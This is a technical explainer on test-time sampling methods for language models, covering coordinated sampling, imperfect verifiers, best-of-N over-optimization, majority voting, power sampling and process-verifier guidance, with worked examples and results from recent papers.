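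Reaching 95% confidence takes at least 0.95/*p* coordinated samples, compared with about 3/*p* independent ones. The three reward levels considered earlier would need at least 4, 32 and 3,167 samples instead of 9, 99 and 9,985. Coordination can therefore cut the number of samples substantially, by up to about two thirds. But a hundred coordinated draws would still have at most a 0.01% chance of finding a one-in-a-million answer, almost exactly the same as independent sampling.

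### What QuasiMoTTo gained in practice

*QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan et al., 2026) coordinates samples by spacing out the random numbers used to generate them. Its most effective version places *k* evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 and shifts them all by the same random amount, wrapping around at 1. Each point on its own is still equally likely to fall anywhere in that range.

Arithmetic coding turns each point into text. It divides the line into one interval per possible first token, with lengths equal to the token probabilities, and picks the token whose interval contains the point. It then divides that interval among the possible second tokens, and so on. The length of a complete answer's interval equals the answer's probability. In the multiplication example, if the correct tokens come first at each step, the correct answer occupies the interval from 0 to 0.3. Four points spaced 0.25 apart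 always include one in this interval, whereas four independent draws include a correct answer only 76% of the time.

The method reaches the *kp* limit here because the correct answer occupies a single interval. If a problem has many correct wordings scattered along the line, several points may hit correct intervals in one batch and none in another. The points are set before the model starts writing, so all the answers can be generated in parallel.

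Li, Zhan and colleagues tested the sampler on number puzzles, mazes, Sudoku and one-dimensional pattern puzzles. It matched the pass@*k* of independent sampling with 25% to 47% fewer samples, and its results came close to the upper limit on all four tasks. Savings of this size are plausible because, on a single hard problem, matching a 50% success rate from independent sampling saves at most 28% of the samples, and matching an 80% rate saves at most half.

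These were favorable conditions. The models had 0.8 or 2 billion parameters, and answers were at most 32 tokens long on two tasks and 280 on the others. For three of the tasks, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 50,000 correct examples, because it otherwise put almost no probability on correct solutions. They note that long reasoning would require a way to spread samples over different solutions rather than different wordings. Using these samples, reinforcement learning on mazes and Sudoku also reached the same accuracy in half as many steps, because fewer batches were all successes or all failures.

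### Samplers that change the distribution

The *kp* limit applies only when each sample follows the model's own distribution. Suppose a model writes one wrong answer with probability 0.9 and one correct answer with probability 0.1. Two samples that each follow this distribution include the correct answer at most 20% of the time, but a list of two distinct answers always includes it. Listing the most probable answers can also do worse than sampling. If 100 wrong strings each have probability 0.007 and the remaining 0.3 is spread over thousands of correct ones, the 100 most probable answers are all wrong, while 100 independent draws almost certainly include a correct one.

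*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) implements the listing approach. Its method generates the greedy answer first, then returns to the most probable unexplored token choice and completes the text greedily from there. With eight answers per problem, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 52.4% of the HumanEval programming problems, compared with 47.6% for random sampling under the same token cutoff. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 reached 48.2%, so the method solved about seven more of the 164 problems than the better baseline.

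Helcig and Jaggi instead reduce repetition among the answers while a diffusion language model generates them. Such a model fills in a response's tokens over several rounds, not strictly from left to right. When the model commits to a token in one answer, the sampler lowers that token's logit at the same position in the others. On GSM8K, with ten answers per problem, this change raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 89.7% to 93.5% when the model wrote in blocks of 32 tokens. Independent answers repeated each other more often when the model treated the whole response as one block. In that setting, the share rose from 67.0% to 87.8%, and the accuracy of individual answers fell by less than one percentage point.

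## What happens when the scorer makes mistakes?

With a perfect scorer, extra draws never make best-of-*n* worse, but real scorers sometimes accept wrong answers (false positives) and reject correct ones (false negatives). False positives do the most damage when the base model puts little probability on correct answers.

Suppose a scorer accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. The table shows what it accepts out of 10,000 samples at two success probabilities.

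| | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 3,000 | 100 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 140 | 198 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 95.5% | 34% |

Low coverage therefore hurts twice: correct answers are rarer, and an accepted answer is less likely to be one of them. Drawing more samples helps only with the first problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a program that returns a random accepted answer, or nothing if the scorer rejects them all. If *a* is the chance that a sample is correct and accepted, and *s* is the chance that the scorer accepts it at all, then

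P(a correct answer is returned) = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ).

The first factor, the share of accepted answers that are correct, does not depend on *n*. The second factor, the chance that the scorer accepts at least one answer, approaches 1 as *n* grows. Their product therefore approaches the first factor but cannot exceed it.

| Draws | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.01, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
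| 10 | 93.3% | 8.8% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 95.5% | 31.9% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 95.5% | 33.6% | over 99.9% |

At *p* = 0.01, false positives lower the success rate by less than one percentage point with ten draws, but eliminate about two thirds of the successes with a thousand. For 95% of accepted answers to be correct, the scorer could accept at most 2.3% of wrong answers at *p* = 0.3 and about 0.05% at *p* = 0.01.

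If there are no false positives, more draws can make up for false negatives. Otherwise, false negatives lower the ceiling too. If the scorer in the example also rejected half of the correct answers, the ceiling at *p* = 0.01 would fall from 34% to 20%. False negatives also lower the success rate when there are few draws. Iyengar studied an agent that fixes software issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, with a language model checking its patches. With one attempt per issue, returning only patches that the checker rated at least 0.5 lowered the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt.

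### The ceiling in programming tasks

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024, revised March 2026), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this ceiling for programs checked by unit tests. Their scorer was the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. They then ran the much larger test suites from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to find out which accepted programs were correct. They used at least 200 samples per problem and model on HumanEval+, and 50 on MBPP+.

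One HumanEval problem asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote a program that did this but also converted every number to an integer. The program passed the original tests, which contained only integers, and failed the larger suite, which included decimals.

Programs that passed the original tests failed the larger suites more often when they came from weaker models. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so even with unlimited draws they could not match one attempt by GPT-4o. Poor tests on some problems caused much of the effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ problems and 128 of 321 MBPP+ problems, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct.

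Iyengar reanalyzed these data by measuring the share of a model's wrong programs that pass the original tests. On HumanEval+, this share rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the original result because stronger models write far fewer wrong programs, so the programs accepted from them are still more reliable. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If another is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is 12%.

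### Why later successes are less trustworthy

If wrong answers carry no penalty, drawing until the scorer accepts something does no harm, because it never lowers the chance of returning a correct answer. But it raises the chance of returning a wrong one. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, each accepted wrong program a penalty between 0 and 8, and no answer a value of 0. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even though computation carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, making no attempts was best.

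False positives become more common in later attempts because the easy problems are already solved. An appendix to the paper models this with easy and hard problems, using figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. A sample is correct 87% of the time on the easy problems, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on the rest. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

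| Attempt | Share of unsolved problems that are hard | Chance that a newly accepted program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a third attempt does more harm than good on average, so the best limit is two attempts.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same effect when researchers collect correct solutions for training. It estimates what share of accepted answers are wrong by dividing the expected rate of false positives by the observed pass rate. If a scorer accepts 2% of wrong answers and only 2.5% of all answers pass, about 80% of the passing answers are wrong. When human experts rechecked accepted answers to mathematics problems, they found more false positives on problems that had needed more attempts. Language models used as judges underestimated how common these false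 positives were.

The best number of attempts varies by model. The share of false positives rose sharply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their experiments cover only short programming tasks with human-written tests. Tests generated by a language model might also reject correct programs.

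### Over-optimization with a graded scorer

When the scorer is a reward model that gives graded scores, a larger *n* makes best-of-*n* more likely to select an answer whose score is much too high. This is called reward over-optimization or reward hacking.

Huang and colleagues measure the reward model's error on a prompt by squaring the difference between the score and the true reward and averaging over the base model's samples. They call this average ε². If ε = 0.01 and rewards range from 0 to 1, every score could be off by 0.01. The same ε could also come from errors of 0.1 on 1% of samples, or errors of 1 on 0.01% of them, with all other scores exact.

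Their first result shows why coverage is necessary. Let *C* be the average coverage coefficient of a better policy, which measures how much more probability that policy gives its answers than the base model does. For any method that draws answers and looks at their scores and probabilities, and any *C* of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is some task and reward model with error ε on which

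shortfall ≥ ¼ × √(*C* × ε²),

where the shortfall is the better policy's average reward minus the method's. With ε = 0.01, this is 0.01 for *C* = 16 and 0.25 for *C* = 10,000, however many samples the method draws.

The square root comes from averaging squared errors over the base model's samples. If good answers make up a share 1/*C* of those samples, the reward model could misjudge all of them by √*C* × ε and still have an average squared error of only ε², provided it scores the rest correctly. Lower coverage therefore allows larger errors on the good answers for the same average error. The result covers the worst case, and an actual reward model may make most of its errors on other answers.

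### Why the number of draws cannot do both jobs

For best-of-*N*, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound with two terms. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and *N* is large enough compared with *C*, then, leaving out constants,

shortfall ≲ *C* × ln(1/ε)/*N* + √(*N* × ε²).

The first term falls as *N* grows, because the draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second term, the loss from over-optimization, grows with *N*. With ε = 0.01, it is √(100 × 0.0001) = 0.1 at *N* = 100 and √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1 at *N* = 10,000. A shortfall of 1 is the whole range of rewards, so the bound guarantees nothing at *N* = 10,000.

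The second term matches a simple bad case. Suppose one answer in *N* has a score that is too high by √*N* × ε, and all other scores are exact. The average squared error is then ε², as required. *N* draws include at least one overrated answer about 63% of the time, and best-of-*N* returns it if its score is the highest. With ε = 0.01, the overrated score is too high by 0.1 at *N* = 100 and by 1 at *N* = 10,000.

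The next table uses *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01 and also leaves out the logarithm.

| *N* | Too few good answers | Over-optimization | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Best-of-*N* has only one setting, *N*, which determines how rare a good answer can be and still turn up, and also limits how much selection can multiply the probability of a rare, overrated answer. Raising *N* to find rarer good answers also loosens that limit. Even with the best *N*, the bound on the shortfall is about (*C* × ε²)^(1/3), or 0.1 in this example, whereas √(*C* × ε²) is only 0.03. The actual shortfall can also exceed √(*C* × ε²). Huang and colleagues prove that for every *N*, there is a task with a small *C* on which best-of-*N* falls short by about ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.046,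 whereas √(*C* × ε²) is about 0.01.

Best-of-*N* does better when the worst-case coverage coefficient is also small. The first term then falls exponentially with *N*, so a moderate number of draws is enough, and a well-chosen *N* comes close to the best possible result. This is the case for right-or-wrong rewards when the better policy is the base model conditioned on success, because both coefficients then equal 1/*p*. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) studies scorers that accept or reject and likewise finds that coverage and the scorer's errors together determine how far a sampling method falls short.

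### A sampler that limits the effect of rare errors

Huang and colleagues propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which has a separate setting, β, for how strongly to favor high scores. The number of draws then affects only how accurately the method can carry out that choice. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw *N* answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ for which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over these answers is 1.
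3. Give each answer the weight max(0, (score − λ)/β). Answers that score below the cutoff get a weight of 0.
4. Go through a fresh set of *N* draws and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight that any score could produce. Return the first accepted answer, or one extra draw if none is accepted.

Suppose a model's answers score 0, 0.4 and 0.8 with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and the highest possible score is 1. With β = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.2 and the weights are 0, 1 and 3. Dividing these by 4, the weight for a score of 1, gives acceptance probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.75. The returned answer then has a 25% chance of scoring 0.4 and a 75% chance of scoring 0.8.

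Now suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but scores 1. Best-of-10,000 draws such an answer at least once 63% of the time, and then always returns it. InferenceTimePessimism multiplies the probability of a worthless answer by about 4, so it returns one about 0.04% of the time, and more draws do not change this. A smaller β favors high scores more. With β = 0.1, almost all the answers the method returns score 0.8, and the rate of worthless answers rises to 0.06%.

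The weights describe the policy that maximizes average score minus β times its χ² divergence from the base model, where the divergence is defined with a factor of one half. With a KL penalty, the largest weight can grow exponentially with 1/β. A sampler would then need far more draws, and rare errors could have a much larger effect.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and enough draws, the guarantee is, up to constants,

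shortfall ≲ √(*C* × ε²) + β × *C* + ε²/β.

A large β keeps the method too close to the base model, while a small one makes it rely too heavily on the scores. At β = ε/√*C*, all three terms equal √(*C* × ε²), which matches the lower bound for any method. With *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01, this β is about 0.003. The method then needs on the order of 300 draws, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with about 100 for best-of-*N* at its best setting. If accuracy starts above the guaranteed level, more draws can still lower it, but not below that level.

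The best β depends on *C* and ε, which are usually unknown, so users have to tune β, for example on problems with known answers.

### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with four reward models on GSM8K, MATH, and the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single sample from the base model, Phi-3-Mini. Best-of-*N* used 8,192 draws, which was also the limit for InferenceTimePessimism.

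| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-*N* | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-*N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | +0.9 | −5.6 | +3.4 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +5.6 | +4.1 | +18.4 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.0 | +12.1 | +41.5 | +41.7 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +12.4 | +13.1 | +26.7 | +21.7 |

Over-optimization was clearest with OASST, the smallest reward model, on GSM8K. Best-of-*N* first improved on the base model, then fell below it as the number of draws increased, while the reward model's scores for the selected answers kept rising. The pessimistic sampler avoided the loss but gained almost nothing, since a weak reward model offers little useful information.

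Across the three benchmarks, InferenceTimePessimism had a higher average than best-of-*N* in 8 of 12 comparisons, but many differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favors InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers report results for its best β but keep *N* at 8,192 for best-of-*N*. They suspect that the differences are small because all the tasks have right-or-wrong rewards, for which best-of-*N* is close to optimal in theory. InferenceTimePessimism's advantage should be larger with graded rewards, such as scores for the quality of a whole proof, but the researchers did not test this.

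### Majority voting

Without a separate scorer, a program can sample many solutions from the model and return the most common final answer. This method, called majority voting or self-consistency, scores each answer by how often the model gives it.

Bay and Yearick prove that, as the number of samples grows, the vote converges to the model's most probable final answer, provided there is only one. If that answer is wrong, more samples make the vote less likely to be correct. For example, suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and its other answers are all different. A single sample is correct 30% of the time. The vote is correct about 11% of the time with 100 samples and less than 0.1% of the time with 1,000, although both sets of samples almost certainly include the correct answer.

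The correct answer does not need a majority. With the same model, 30% would be enough to win if each wrong answer were less common than that. As the number of samples grows, accuracy under voting therefore approaches the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct.

Bay and Yearick drew 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on each MATH-500 problem. A single sample was correct about 27% of the time. Voting reached 45% by about 64 samples and then barely improved, although at least one sample was correct on 88% of the problems. The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so in more than half of the problems that voting solved, the correct answer was the most common one but not a majority.

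### Power sampling

Power sampling uses the probability of the whole text instead of the frequency of its final answer. It raises the probability of every possible text to a power α and rescales the results to sum to 1. At α = 4, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each next-token choice separately. Suppose a model writes two letters and produces *ab* with probability 0.4 and *ba* and *bb* with probability 0.3 each. Power sampling with α = 2 squares these probabilities to give weights of 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, so the probability of *ab* rises to 47%. A temperature of ½ instead squares the first-letter probabilities, 0.4 for *a* and 0.6 for *b*, which favors *b* and reduces the chance of starting with *a* to 31%. Power sampling favors a first step that leads to one very probable answer,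 even if another first step is more probable by itself.

Computing the new probabilities exactly would require summing over every possible text. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample when only relative probabilities are known. Their program starts with a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position, rewrites everything from there, and keeps either the old or the new version. The chance of keeping the new version depends on the two texts' probabilities raised to the power α, with a correction for how likely each rewrite was. After ten rounds the program adds another block, and later rounds can revise any earlier part of the answer. On MATH500, the method uses nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

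The table gives the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved with one returned answer. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |

Power sampling performed best on all three benchmarks, but lowering the temperature alone achieved most of the same gain over ordinary sampling. On MATH500, lowering the temperature added 19.4 percentage points, compared with 25.2 for power sampling.

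Power sampling can help only to the extent that correct answers are among the model's more probable ones, and correctness seems less closely tied to probability on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the method with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, ordinary and power sampling both solved 10.0%. On 30 problems from 2025, power sampling raised accuracy from 9.6% to 13.8%, but greedy decoding reached 13.3% with far less computation. Across the AIME problems, power sampling also raised the share of responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text can be very probable because each repeat makes the next one easier to predict.

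A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), changes the starting point for rewriting to positions where the model was uncertain about the next token. These positions are more likely to be decision points than ones chosen at random.

### More probability on correct answers, but worse votes

Yang, Sun and Ma (August 2026) found in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that combining the two methods, by first making correct solutions more probable and then taking a vote, often makes the answers worse.

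In one experiment, researchers drew eight answers per problem from each of three models with between 4 and 9 billion parameters. They then compared an equal vote with one that weighted each answer as power sampling at α = 4 would. The weighted vote did worse in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, including all six on mathematics and physics. In the worst case, a Nemotron model's accuracy on olympiad-style mathematics fell from 34.1% with the equal vote to 15.7% with the weighted vote, which was below the 21.5% accuracy of a single random sample.

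The vote can fail even when correct answers gain probability. Suppose a model has three ways of reaching the correct answer, each with probability 0.12, and one way of reaching one wrong answer, with probability 0.18. The remaining 0.46 is spread across a very large number of other wrong answers.

| Final answer | Before | After, with α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (three solutions) | 36% | 37% |
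| Main wrong answer (one solution) | 18% | 63% |
| All other wrong answers | 46% | almost 0% |

A single sample is slightly more likely to be correct afterward, and pass@*k* rises slightly for every *k*. But the correct answer, which previously won the vote 36% to 18%, now loses. In one of the settings that Yang and colleagues examined in detail, the average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.433 to 0.464, while its average lead over its strongest competitor fell from 0.132 to −0.072.

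A second cause is that the same α has a much larger effect on some prompts than on others, because the effect depends on how widely the probabilities of the sampled texts vary. On some prompts, nearly all the weight goes to one text, which then decides the vote. Longer texts also tend to have lower total probability, so the weighting may favor short answers over careful ones.

Their repair ranks the answers to each problem by probability and gives higher-ranked answers more weight, with the weight levelling off near the top. It beat the equal vote in five of nine settings, tied in one, and lost by at most one percentage point in the other three. This removes most of the damage, but the equal vote remains a strong baseline. The researchers reweighted existing samples instead of running the power sampler for each vote. In a separate check on 1,118 questions, the two methods returned the same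 answer 99.6% of the time.

### Are better scorers solving the problem?

The damage from false positives depends on how often the scorer makes them, and scorers are improving. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li et al., July 2026) introduced a way to get more precise scores from an existing language model without training it.

A typical language-model judge outputs a single score, so two answers of different quality often tie. Kwok and colleagues instead average the 20 possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. If the judge puts 60% on a score of 15 and 40% on a score of 16, the average is 15.4. They also repeat the evaluation and use separate criteria for whether an answer meets the requirements, has the right output and is free of errors. A tournament of pairwise comparisons then selects the answer.

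They tested these changes on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. A conventional judge gave equal scores in 27% of comparisons between a successful and a failed attempt, and the new scores eliminated these ties. Going from 1 to 20 score levels raised the share of pairs that the judge ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%, and combining the three criteria gave 78.3%, which still left more than a fifth of the comparisons wrong. Repeating the evaluation helped less each time, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes on hard cases.

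| Benchmark | Average single attempt | New scorer | Perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, five attempts by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one attempt by each of three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The scorer achieved 38% of the possible improvement on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench Verified. These gains are useful, but most attempts at these tasks already succeed, so the results provide little evidence about prompts where only one answer in a hundred is correct.

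Adding more judges does not reliably help either, because different models can make the same mistakes. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500 problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Replacing a single judge call with a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges changed final accuracy by no more than 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the same change added 4.8 points with 64 candidate answers.

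Some of the largest improvements come from changing how a judge looks for errors. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested a method that proposes specific errors in a proof and then checks each one. The method rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs and only 2 of 50 valid ones for problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. When judges instead voted on each solution as a whole, with a threshold chosen in the same way to protect valid proofs, they rejected none of the invalid ones.

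This is a large improvement, but the method still accepted 22% of the invalid proofs. If those error rates held for a model that writes a valid proof 30% of the time, about 65% of the accepted proofs would be valid. For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, the figure would be about 4%.

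## When does guiding each step beat ranking whole answers?

Reranking scores an answer only after the model has finished it, so an early mistake wastes everything written after it. Suppose an answer consists of 20 choices between two options, only one sequence of choices is correct, and the model picks each option with probability one half. A whole answer is then correct with probability 1/2²⁰, so finding the correct one takes 1,048,576 samples on average, or about 21 million choices. If a perfect check follows each choice, the program can redraw a wrong choice immediately. Each position then takes two draws on average, so the whole answer takes an average of 40 choices.

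*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any length *D*. The average number of single-step draws falls from *D* × 2ᴰ without the checks to 2*D* with them. Checking less often loses much of this reduction.

| Choices between checks | Average draws to pass each check | Total choices written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40 |
| 5 | 32 | 640 |
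| 10 | 1,024 | 20,480 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 |

Step-by-step checking saves work because the difficulties of the steps add up, whereas in whole-answer sampling they multiply. If the correct steps have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, whole-answer sampling needs 1/(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × …) complete answers on average, and step-by-step checking needs 1/*p*₁ + 1/*p*₂ + … single steps. The difference is small on an easy problem. In the multiplication example, where the three correct values have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.75, whole-answer sampling writes 10 values on average and step-by-step checking writes 4.6.

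### Sequence-level and step-level coverage

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) states the general result using two coverage coefficients. The sequence-level coefficient is the worst-case coverage coefficient defined earlier, which compares complete answers. The step-level coefficient is the largest ratio of the target policy's probability to the base model's for any single next step, given the same text so far. A step can be one token or a longer block of text.

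In the opening example, if the target is the base model's distribution conditioned on success, the sequence-level coefficient is 2²⁰ and the step-level coefficient is 2. Rejection sampling of whole answers takes time proportional to the sequence-level coefficient, while step-by-step sampling with exact guidance takes time proportional to the step-level coefficient times the number of steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

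The step-level coefficient is never larger than the sequence-level one, but the two can be equal. Suppose an answer depends on one unusual idea that the model generates once in a million tries, and everything else is routine. Both coefficients are about a million, and guidance saves only the computation needed to finish each failed answer.

Suppose a correct answer takes 20 steps, and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of sampling one of them correctly and a one-half chance for each of the other 19. Sampling whole answers then needs about 524 billion draws, while guided sampling needs about a million single-step draws. The hardest step accounts for nearly all of those million draws, so guided sampling still depends on the model giving every correct next step enough probability.

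### A task that defeats any unguided method

Botta and colleagues construct a task on which every method without a process verifier needs exponentially many queries to the model. The difficulty on this task is therefore not limited to crude methods like best-of-*n*, which failed in the opening example.

The task is to produce a 20-digit binary string that has an even number of ones and that the model can generate. The model generates the first 19 digits at random, then adds a last digit that makes the number of ones odd. The exception is one hidden 19-digit prefix, after which the last digit makes the number even, so only one string qualifies.

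An algorithm may ask the model to continue any text. If the text has fewer than 19 digits, the model's reply is a coin flip that carries no information about the hidden prefix. After 19 digits, the reply shows only whether those digits are the hidden prefix, so the algorithm has to search through 2¹⁹ = 524,288 prefixes.

Botta and colleagues give a lower bound of 2ᴰ⁻¹ queries for strings of length *D*. Trying the prefixes in random order without repeats takes about half as many on average, so their constant seems too large by a factor of two, but the growth is exponential in both cases.

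Their process verifier would not help with this task. It accepts a prefix if any continuation satisfies the constraint, even one the model would never write. Every 19-digit prefix has an even continuation, so the verifier accepts them all. A verifier that accounted for the model's behavior would reject each digit that differs from the hidden prefix, and about 39 draws would be enough.

A second theorem in the paper shows that the obstacle can also be computational. In its example, the model randomly chooses which numbers from a list to include, and the chosen numbers must add up to an exact target. Checking a sum is easy, but finding a suitable selection is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. A perfect process verifier would have to decide whether a partial selection can still reach the target, which is just as hard, so guidance only moves the difficulty into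 building the verifier.

### The value of an unfinished answer

The most useful score a process verifier could return for a partial answer is its value, the average reward over the base model's completions of it. For right-or-wrong rewards, this is the chance that the model finishes correctly. In the multiplication example, the value is 0.3 at the start, 0.6 after the model writes 340, 0.75 after it writes 68, and 1 after it writes 408.

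With exact values, a program can choose each next step with probability proportional to

(base model's probability of the step) × (value after the step).

In the earlier example, the model starts with method A or method B equally often and finishes correctly 90% of the time after A and 50% after B. The weights for A and B are 0.45 and 0.25, so the program chooses A 64% of the time. After that, it gives weight only to steps that can still lead to a correct answer.

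This rule multiplies the base probability of each step by the ratio of the value after the step to the value before it. Over a whole answer, the intermediate values in these ratios cancel, leaving the final reward divided by the starting value. The program therefore samples exactly from the base model's distribution conditioned on success, and it never has to throw away a finished answer.

Many process verifiers instead estimate whether the latest step is correct. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* that a model can restate the problem or list its constraints without making progress. Such steps are correct, but the value of the partial solution may stay low. The researchers therefore train a second predictor by sampling ten continuations of each partial solution and recording what fraction reach the right answer.

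If rewards are graded, a search that always keeps the partial answers with the highest values can fail even when those values are exact. In an example by Rohatgi and colleagues, answers have 20 binary digits. Those that start with 1 always earn 1/512, while those that start with 0 earn 1 if their last ten digits are all 0 and nothing otherwise. The value is 1/512 after a first digit of 1 and 1/1,024 after a 0. Unless beam search keeps more than 512 partial answers, it drops every one that starts with 0 and ends with a reward of 1/512. Sampling in proportion to value starts with 0 a third of the time, and in those cases it always earns 1. With right-or-wrong rewards and exact values, this failure can't happen, because any partial answer with a positive value can still become fully correct.

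### How small errors build up

Exact values are rarely available, so developers usually train a verifier to predict how sampled continuations turn out. Its estimates are somewhat wrong at every step.

In one example by Rohatgi and colleagues, a model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and an answer is valid if it contains no *c*. With exact values, the program would choose *a* and *b* equally often. If the verifier overrates every text that ends in *a* by 10%, the program picks *a* 52.4% of the time.

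This bias becomes easy to detect over a long answer. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Using a normal approximation, the distance between the distribution of the program's answers and the intended distribution is about 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. All of the program's answers are still valid, so errors can distort the mix of answers without lowering accuracy.

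Accuracy can fall just as quickly if the verifier accepts wrong steps. In the example with 20 binary choices, suppose the verifier accepts every correct choice and a fixed share of wrong ones, with each error independent of the others. An exact checker tests each finished answer, and the program restarts if it is wrong.

| Wrong choices accepted | Finished answers that are correct | Choices written per correct answer |
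|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 40 |
| 2% | 67% | 58 |
| 10% | 15% | 245 |
| 50% | 0.03% | about 89,000 |
| 100% (no guidance) | 0.0001% | about 21 million |

A poor verifier is still far better than none in this example, provided that an exact check follows at the end. False rejections can do more harm, because a verifier that always rejects a particular correct choice blocks the only path to the answer, however many samples are drawn. With a 2% chance of such an error at each of the 20 choices, this happens on about a third of problems.

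A verifier can also fail because its estimates lag behind the text. In another example by Rohatgi and colleagues, the reward is the share of ones in a string of binary digits, and the target policy writes a 1 about 73% of the time. The verifier reports the exact value of the text as it stood one digit earlier. Its estimates are never wrong by more than a factor of two, but they don't depend on the digit just added. The guided program therefore writes ones only half the time, as the base model does.

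Errors don't accumulate in this way if the estimates are consistent, meaning they are the exact values for some other reward. The program then samples correctly for that other reward, and its overall error depends only on how far the two rewards differ. Training a verifier to predict each value separately doesn't ensure that its estimates are consistent.

### A random walk that can go back

The late verifier provides useful information, but only after the program has gone on to later steps. Rohatgi and colleagues use this information in VGB, a sampler that can delete its most recent step. VGB moves randomly through a tree of partial answers, with the empty text at the root and complete answers at the leaves.

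At each turn, VGB stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise it moves one step forward or one step back, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

- for each possible next step, the base model's probability of the step times the estimated value after it
- for deleting the latest step, the estimated value of the current text.

With the late verifier, VGB moves back 65% of the time after writing a 0 and 41% after writing a 1, not counting turns when it doesn't move. It is therefore more likely to delete a 0 than a 1, although the verifier never rates a digit before VGB writes it.

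Errors in the estimated values of partial answers also don't change the long-run mix of complete answers. They affect only how long VGB takes to reach it. If we multiply all the weights at a partial answer by the base model's probability of writing it, the link between any text and its one-step extension has the same weight from both ends, namely the base probability of the longer text times its estimated value. In the long run, a random walk with this symmetry visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete answer has only one link, and if the verifier scores finished answers exactly, its weight is the answer's base probability times its true reward. VGB therefore visits complete answers in proportion to that product. Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced a similar walk in 1989 for sampling solutions to counting problems.

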